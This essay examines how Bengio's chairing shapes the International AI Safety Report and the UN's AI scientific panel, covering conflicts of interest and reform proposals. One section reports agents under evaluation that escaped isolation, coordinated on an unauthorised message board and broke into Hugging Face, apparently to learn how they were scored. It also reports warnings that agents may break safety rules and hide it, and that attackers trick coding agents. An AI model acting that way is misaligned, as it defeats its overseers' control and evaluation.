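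Chairs still expressed public views after the review. Soon after his election in 2023, Skea told *Der Spiegel* that warming of more than 1.5°C would not end the world but would make it more dangerous. He wanted to prevent despair, but some campaigners might have preferred a gloomier chair, so a chair's opinions can draw complaints from either side of the debate.

### The UN's AI panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a more direct comparison because Bengio also leads it, though under different rules. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel must produce a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military. It can also publish briefs on subjects it chooses, but it may not prescribe policy.

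The Secretary-General proposed the UN panel's 40 members and the General Assembly appointed them. They include 19 women and 21 men, and no more than two share a nationality. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, they elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio selects the writers of the International AI Safety Report, but the panel members who elected him did not owe him their seats.

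The panel is less strict about company involvement, though. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft among the panel's members. Company staff therefore help write the UN's assessments, whereas they only review drafts of Bengio's International AI Safety Report.

Members of the UN's AI panel serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed this. Its author, Tony Oweke, had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Euronews (2026) quoted an objection that the finished panel was "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate", which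 concerns the UN's role rather than Bengio.

### The same chair with a broader mandate

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its members first met. The table shows the approximate length of the report's seven domains, measured from the start of one section to the start of the next, with an example of what the panel reported in each.

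| Domain | Pages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 | AI's improvement has not slowed and may be speeding up |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse without it later |
| The economy | 1 | Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of ten |
| Security, systems and the environment | 3 | Attackers tricked AI coding agents in up to 84% of attempts |
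| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | False claims from AI persuaded people as well as true ones |
| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | 2 | A translation into Tigrinya turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" |
| Management, governance and reliability | 3 | There are over 40 types of governance instrument, and people rarely measure their effects |

The panel does not give loss of control its own section. It puts the topic first in a list of nine points about AI agents and, in the security domain, names it as a prominent risk alongside bias, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A chair who could impose his own priorities would probably have given it more attention. Tucker and colleagues have a point about the prominence of catastrophic risk, since the panel opens its findings with fast-growing capabilities and weak safeguards.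 But their further charge that the panel treated existing harms thinly is less convincing, given the space it devotes to rights, languages and children.

The panel wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more agency, but it did not mention experts who find such scenarios implausible. It also adopted the phrase "evidence dilemma" but presented the dilemma more one-sidedly than the International AI Safety Report does, warning that evidence might come too late and saying almost nothing about the harm that premature rules could do. It called for legal incentives to make companies build safer systems and wrote that agentic AI "demands action", which is hard to reconcile with a ban on prescribing policy.

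A panel of 40 people with two elected chairs produced a text with broader coverage and more urgent language than the report over which Bengio had the final say. His formal power is therefore unlikely to be the main source of such urgent language. He may have persuaded the other members, or they may have already agreed with him. The panel also had little time and more recent evidence. In April 2026, for instance, AI models found serious flaws in widely used software that decades of human checks had missed.

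Ressa's presence did not make the panel more sceptical about AI risk. She campaigns for press freedom and reliable information, and the panel devoted a section to the claim that AI can "erode the shared reality". It also said the most urgent change in governance was to move from moderating content to regulating the systems behind it. Salvaggio, who saw Bengio's influence in the panel's definition of AI, praised a line from that part of the report. Both co-chairs' concerns feature prominently, though the resolution that created the panel would have justified covering either subject anyway.

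The panel was also worse than Bengio's report at showing disagreement. Its members declared a "broad consensus" and added that nobody had to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues objected that this obscured differences the panel was supposed to document. Bengio at least printed Seoighe's dissent in the 2024 interim report and named him as the dissenter.

### The brief on loss of control

METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by agents under evaluation at OpenAI. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the evaluation. The UN panel released its brief on the incident on 21 September, two days before Bengio spoke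 to the Security Council.

The break-in is enough to explain why the brief covers it. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and that California later sued the company over it. METR's findings came out a month before the brief, and Bengio does not run METR.

His influence is more likely to show in the brief's framing. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the press release for the brief, the panel called overlooked cybersecurity practices the "default interpretation" of the incident. It then described a "more insidious and grave concern", that current training methods can give agents goals of their own and lead them to break safety rules and conceal it. Another chair might have put the first lesson in the headline and left the second for later. The release quotes Bengio and the panel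 member Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI engineering, but not Ressa. Lu takes a calmer tone and points to methods that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already use to manage dangerous systems.

The panel declined to predict severe loss of control, but warned that its uncertainty was not evidence that the systems would stay controllable. It also distinguished what had happened from what more capable agents might do. This was more cautious than Bengio's statement to AFP a week earlier that humanity was "losing control". Either his colleagues restrained him or he accepted a higher standard of evidence for a joint document. Both would be reassuring, but the published documents do not show which it was.

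### The dispute over funders

Four days after the brief came out, Ahmed reported in *Byline Times* that the "supposedly independent" panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to his headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

That acknowledgement does not mean that conflicts affected the report, because the UN's check of members' interests is supposed to find them. The UN requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. Kahl, a critic of Bengio's overlapping roles, held the panel up as a good example. He wrote that the UN had assessed members' declarations before nominating them and had agreed on remedies where necessary, including recusal from decisions. He contrasted this with the British government's answer to a House of Lords question about the Alignment Project, which did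 not specify what interests the project's advisers, including Bengio, had declared.

But outsiders cannot check the UN's work either. Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations by individual members. The panel named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Germany has also promised money to LawZero, the laboratory of the panel's co-chair.

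LawZero has the kind of donors that worried Ahmed. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Coefficient Giving, under its earlier name, gave OpenAI US$30 million in 2017. It is hard to say which way such ties would push Bengio. An investor in Anthropic might want its models to look safe, but Tallinn and Coefficient Giving have also paid for much of the research that warns about AI. Publishing the declarations would let readers base their arguments on facts, though it would not settle the question.

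### Reforms for AI assessments

Most of the detailed proposals come from two papers. Pouget and colleagues wrote the first for the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in 2024, before the UN panel existed. Morse, Trager and Lall wrote the second, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), in response to an early draft of the UN's plans. Robert Trager worked on both, so the papers are not fully independent.

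Pouget and colleagues wanted two assessments. Governments would help to write a broad UN report every few years, and independent scientists would write a narrow yearly report on advanced AI, with a permanent host such as the OECD or the International Science Council. A group of academics, rather than one chair, would have editorial control of the yearly report. They thought the two projects could share some experts and staff, but warned that too much entanglement would spread the problems of one to the other. Having Bengio lead both entangles them considerably, because a government that distrusts him cannot turn to the other assessment for a second opinion.

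Morse and colleagues proposed a council of 40 governments to check a report by independent experts. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. If 20 governments found a passage on loss of control too gloomy, they would be seven votes short of the 27 needed to change it, so the passage would stand with up to 20 footnotes. Readers would then know how common the objection was, which they could not learn from Seoighe's lone dissent in 2024.

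| Reform | Proposed or used by | Complaint it would answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial control by a group | Pouget and colleagues | One person decides the wording | Someone still has to choose the group |
| Two-thirds vote to change the text | Morse and colleagues | Panel members cannot overrule the chair | Gives governments power over scientific claims |
| Footnotes of dissent | Morse and colleagues | Later editions have no section of differing views | The disputed wording stays |
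| Inclusion of all credible positions | Morse and colleagues | The best sceptical arguments are missing | Someone has to decide what is credible |
| No current ties to industry or government | Morse and colleagues | Contributors have a stake in the findings | Does not cover strong opinions |
| Public declarations and recusal | Tucker and colleagues | Readers cannot see contributors' interests | Some experts may refuse to take part |
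| Published reasons for the choice of topics | Tucker and colleagues | Nobody explained the cuts of 2026 in detail | Reasons can be written to fit the decision |
| Elected chair | IPCC and UN panel | One government chose Bengio | Invites lobbying, as in 2002 |
| Co-chairs | UN panel | Nobody balances the chair's opinions | The two may share the same bias |

Neither paper argues for an elected chair. The UN draft that Morse and colleagues discussed provided for co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. That would answer a complaint about geography. To answer the complaint about Bengio's opinions, the second chair would have to disagree with him about AI risk, as Arvind Narayanan does, and the two would need a rule for what to print when they could not agree. They could print both positions, but the report would be longer and less tidy.

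A vote among the writers would be easier to arrange than a council of governments, and it wouldn't give ministers control over the science. But it would do less good while Bengio chose the writers. Electing the chair would have a similar limit, because the winner would have the same powers. Changing who has the final say therefore matters more than changing how the chair is chosen.

The easiest reforms need no new institution. The secretariat could publish the panel's comments with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does. It could also publish contributors' interests and the reasons for including or dropping each topic, and adopt guidelines on public statements like those the InterAcademy Council recommended for the IPCC, a subject the Carnegie and Oxford papers do not address. Kahl found that Bengio's last documented term as chair ended on 31 March 2026, with no sign of a renewal. If that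 is right, the governments could settle the rules before they appoint anyone to lead the next edition.
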